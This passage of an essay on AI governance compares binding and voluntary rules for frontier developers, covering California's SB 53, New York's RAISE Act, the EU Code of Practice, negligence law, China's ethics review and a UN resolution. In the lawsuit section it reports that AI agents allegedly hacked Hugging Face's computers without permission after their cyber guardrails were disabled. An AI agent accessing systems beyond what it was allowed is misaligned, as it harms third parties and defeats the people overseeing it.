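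Deception law protects customers who relied on a false claim better than it protects people affected by a program they did not choose. A welfare claimant whom a program wrongly flags for investigation, for example, may never have read anything its maker published.

### A duty to follow one's own framework

California has gone further and made some promises compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its most capable models. The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the risks of models it uses only internally.

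*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" of certain kinds of disaster that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The act therefore does not cover an unfair hiring program, however many people it harms.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by seeking a civil penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the act's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). For a developer just above that threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation would be about 0.2% of annual revenue.

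A developer can still rewrite its framework. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as quoted by Public.Law, requires it to review the text at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that the legislature did not define "material". The legislature also did not require developers to list every change.

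The 30 days also leave a gap. A developer could relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 10 March and publish the new text on 31 March. For three weeks after the release, the public framework would still show the old threshold. California also bans materially misleading statements about compliance with a framework, which might cover such a case, but no court has had to decide.

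The first public dispute under the act was about wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage for any model with that rating, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. OpenAI had explained in the model's safety report that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with an ability to work alone over long periods, which it believed the model lacked.

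Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Before 2026, a company accused of breaking its own policy could ignore the accusation. In this dispute, OpenAI had to argue that its reading was correct, because its framework now had legal force and a state official could contest that reading in court. But the quality of the rule still depends on the company that wrote it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the legal minimum as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

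New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's law much more closely. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and adhere to them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The legislature also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

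The important difference from California is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If that office defined what a framework must contain, developers would have less freedom to set themselves an easy standard. It may not get the chance. President Trump issued an order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI shortly before Hochul first signed the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

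### A voluntary code tied to a law

The European Union uses a voluntary code to fill in the details of a binding law. Since August 2025 the AI Act has imposed broad duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. For example, the makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the Act does not describe how. Independent experts therefore wrote a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

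About two dozen companies signed the Code within weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta has the same duties under the Act as Google does. Signing the Code changes how a company proves compliance. A signatory can point to the Code, and the Commission has committed to focusing on whether the company follows it. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission has had the power to impose fines since August 2026, and signing the Code does not guarantee that a company will avoid them.

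Under the safety chapter, signatories must maintain a framework and send each update to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. California law requires developers to publish the whole framework, apart from permitted redactions, so the public may learn more under the Californian rule and officials more under the European one. Companies would also find it harder to satisfy the European rule with a weak framework, because the Code sets out what a framework must contain.

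### From seven requirements to the AI Act

The AI Act grew partly out of the guidelines that the European expert group published in 2019. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess students, cover most of the guidelines' seven key requirements. Principles had shaped regulation before in medicine, when American officials rewrote their research rules in light of the Belmont Report.

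| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems | What the Act leaves out or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A person must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Broader concerns about manipulation, apart from some bans |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Checks on the quality of training data | Privacy, mostly left to existing data protection law |
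| Transparency | Automatic logs, and instructions for the organisation using the system | Only a limited right to an explanation for the person affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Examination of data for possible bias | A general duty to be fair |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Almost nothing | Left mainly to voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Technical documentation, assessment before sale, and fines | Easier compensation; the Commission withdrew a proposed liability law in 2025 |

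The requirements that engineers could turn into tests and documents survived best. An inspector can check whether someone is able to stop a system, but would struggle to measure "societal well-being". The drafters also avoided the dispute over how to define a fair algorithm by requiring developers to look for bias without telling them which measure to equalise.

The guidelines addressed everyone who builds or uses AI, but the Act's heaviest duties apply only to listed uses, and the Act adds no new duties for many ordinary systems. In 2023 the European Parliament tried to add an article applying six general principles, based on the expert group's work, to all AI systems, but it was dropped in negotiations with member states. The guidelines' seven requirements now appear in one of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but are not binding.

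Legislators only partly adopted the four red lines that Klöver and Fanta listed. Some social scoring is now illegal, and people must be told when they are talking to a machine unless it is obvious. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing persons and preventing terrorist attacks. The Act does not apply to military systems, so it does not restrict research on autonomous weapons. Metzinger lost the argument in the expert group but later got perhaps half of what he wanted from legislators, who were not bound by the group's rule of consensus.

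### Contracts, certificates and reasonable care

Putting a public promise into a contract gives it a specific recipient, who can sue if it is broken. OpenAI needed the approval of California attorney general Rob Bonta when it restructured in 2025. The resulting binding agreement included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Under such an agreement, the state can allege a breach without showing that anyone was misled.

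Customers can also make voluntary commitments enforceable by writing them into contracts. Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithms that require suppliers to give the city information about how their systems work and to allow audits. A large city has the bargaining power to insist on such clauses, but a small charity that subscribes to a chatbot accepts whatever terms the company offers.

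Certification gives a voluntary standard consequences. A firm certified under ISO 42001 has to pass repeated audits to keep its certificate, and a buyer may refuse to deal with a firm that fails one. Some legislators also reward companies for following voluntary standards. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed the voluntary AI risk framework written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency.

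Voluntary texts can also affect negligence lawsuits, in which a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Common practice in an industry is evidence of what is reasonable, but it is not conclusive. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Their radios did not work, so the crews never heard the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 an appeal court held the owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If most frontier developers adopt the outside audits in the Joint Commitment, a developer without them will look careless in court, although a developer that has them could still lose.

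A company's own publications can be used against it as well. Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, noting that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A developer that names a danger in its framework will have trouble claiming later that the danger was unforeseeable.

Two other suits over AI agents do not depend on promises. On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House signing, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group accuses OpenAI of accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, and of disabling its agents' cyber guardrails before setting them tasks they could not solve as intended. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access. OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing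 that the agents acted by themselves, because California abolished that defence in 2025.

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs only if they have lost money or property. OpenAI's agents had hacked a different company, but LASST argued that responding to the incident had diverted its own staff and resources. In November four other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same law, and they too ask for an injunction (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). If the plaintiffs in either case win, the court could order a developer to follow a safety rule that it never promised to follow.

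### China's compulsory ethics review

China made ethics committees compulsory for some AI research. Its government published ethical norms for AI in 2021 without penalties for ignoring them. Two years later, ten government bodies issued trial measures on reviewing the ethics of science and technology, which have been in force since December 2023. Universities, research institutes and companies that work on AI must set up a review committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, some from outside the organisation, and it can refuse a project.

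Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include algorithms that can mobilise the public or steer opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where there are risks to health or safety. An American university's review board would not normally consider such effects on society. Stanford's panel did consider them, but could only recommend a refusal. On paper, the Chinese committees therefore have more power over AI research than either body.

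The ethics committees are less convincing as independent forums, because each organisation chooses the members of the committee that reviews it and the state decides which subjects are sensitive. A rule about algorithms that steer opinion can shield the government from public opposition as well as protect citizens from manipulation. Little public evidence exists on how often the committees refuse approval. Compulsory review guarantees that somebody will ask ethical questions, but the people affected may have no influence over which ones.

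### Does binding law close the gap?

Many critics of voluntary frameworks assume that companies would behave better under binding rules. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for evidence in reports of AI failures. They started with 1,365 records from the public AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026 after removing scams, deliberate misuse and other cases that did not fit. They then used software to search the reports for signs that organisations had taken the measures set out in the AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and NIST's voluntary framework.

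In 77.1% of the incidents, the software found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires once a high-risk system is in use. Of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied, 92.2% had too little public evidence for any verdict.

But these figures are not evidence that the AI Act has failed, because its duties for high-risk systems were not in force when the incidents happened. The database also includes incidents from around the world, and a journalist writing about a faulty system may have no reason to mention how the company monitored it. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that they measured public evidence, not legal guilt.

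Another problem is that much of the gap in their most striking comparison may come from the scoring. Of the 24 incidents that organisations detected through their own monitoring, 87.5% counted as at least partly compliant with the Act's monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders detected. But the software used the method of detection as one of its signs of compliance, so an incident that a company had caught itself was more likely to count as compliant.

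Mumtaz and colleagues' data do not support their further suggestion that binding obligations appear to outperform voluntary ones. The voluntary NIST framework came out best, with high alignment in 48.8% of incidents, mainly because organisations had withdrawn or suspended the system in more than half of all cases, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. Their most important finding is that outsiders discovered 95% of the incidents. The database probably overstates this share, since companies rarely publicise failures they catch early, but it is still a reason for caution about any law that relies on companies to find and report their own mistakes.

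Binding rules can also arrive late. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026. An amendment that took effect a few days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. More than nine years will have passed since the expert group first met before an authority can enforce most of the group's requirements.

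Another worry is that companies will promise less once promises carry legal risk. A developer that is 90% sure it can run a certain test before every release may announce the test if the worst outcome of missing one is embarrassment. If missing one could bring a fine or a lawsuit, its lawyers will prefer "may" to "will", and the public will get a weaker text that the company fully complies with.

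There are some signs that companies may commit to less when their promises can be enforced. Meta gave legal uncertainty as a reason for not signing the European Code, and OpenAI settled the ambiguity in its framework by adopting the narrower reading. Anthropic now maintains a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, alongside the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with two such documents could keep its ambitious promises in the voluntary one, which no attorney general enforces. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance document, so readers can't check its list of changes against the old texts.

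None of this proves that fear of liability led a company to weaken a particular promise. Anthropic gave other reasons for abandoning its promise to pause, and California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, so using a second document gives only partial protection. Companies still have an incentive to promise less, and it is strongest under laws that punish a company for breaking its own rules without setting a minimum for what those rules contain. Legislators can reduce that incentive by setting the minimum themselves, as the European Code partly does, but they then need to know what the minimum should be, which voluntary experiments were supposed to show.

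### Speed and reach

Supporters of soft law have a good argument that it can be faster than legislation. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and few legislatures could have passed a statute by then. But legislation can also move quickly. California's legislature passed SB 53 in less than nine months, although the governor had vetoed an earlier, stricter bill.

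The case for voluntary texts is stronger on reach. No legislature can bind the whole world, but governments that would never accept a common AI law will sometimes agree to a shared text that isn't binding. On 6 October 2026 the United Nations Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored it, and it passed without a vote, as the law professor Yuval Shany explains in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*.

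The resolution affirms that international law applies to the design, development and use of AI. It calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own rules, and supports impact assessments by governments and businesses. It also names concerns that the older frameworks seldom mentioned, including labour standards, the environment and languages with few digital resources. Shany welcomes it but thinks it falls short in several ways.

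A text that passes without a vote has some of the weaknesses of the European group's consensus, since a government can let it pass and then do nothing to follow it. But the Council's earlier work gives some reason for patience. In 2011 it endorsed the non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Resolution 63/15 cites. Six years later France passed a law that requires its largest companies to plan how to prevent human rights abuses by their subsidiaries and suppliers, and allows victims to sue.
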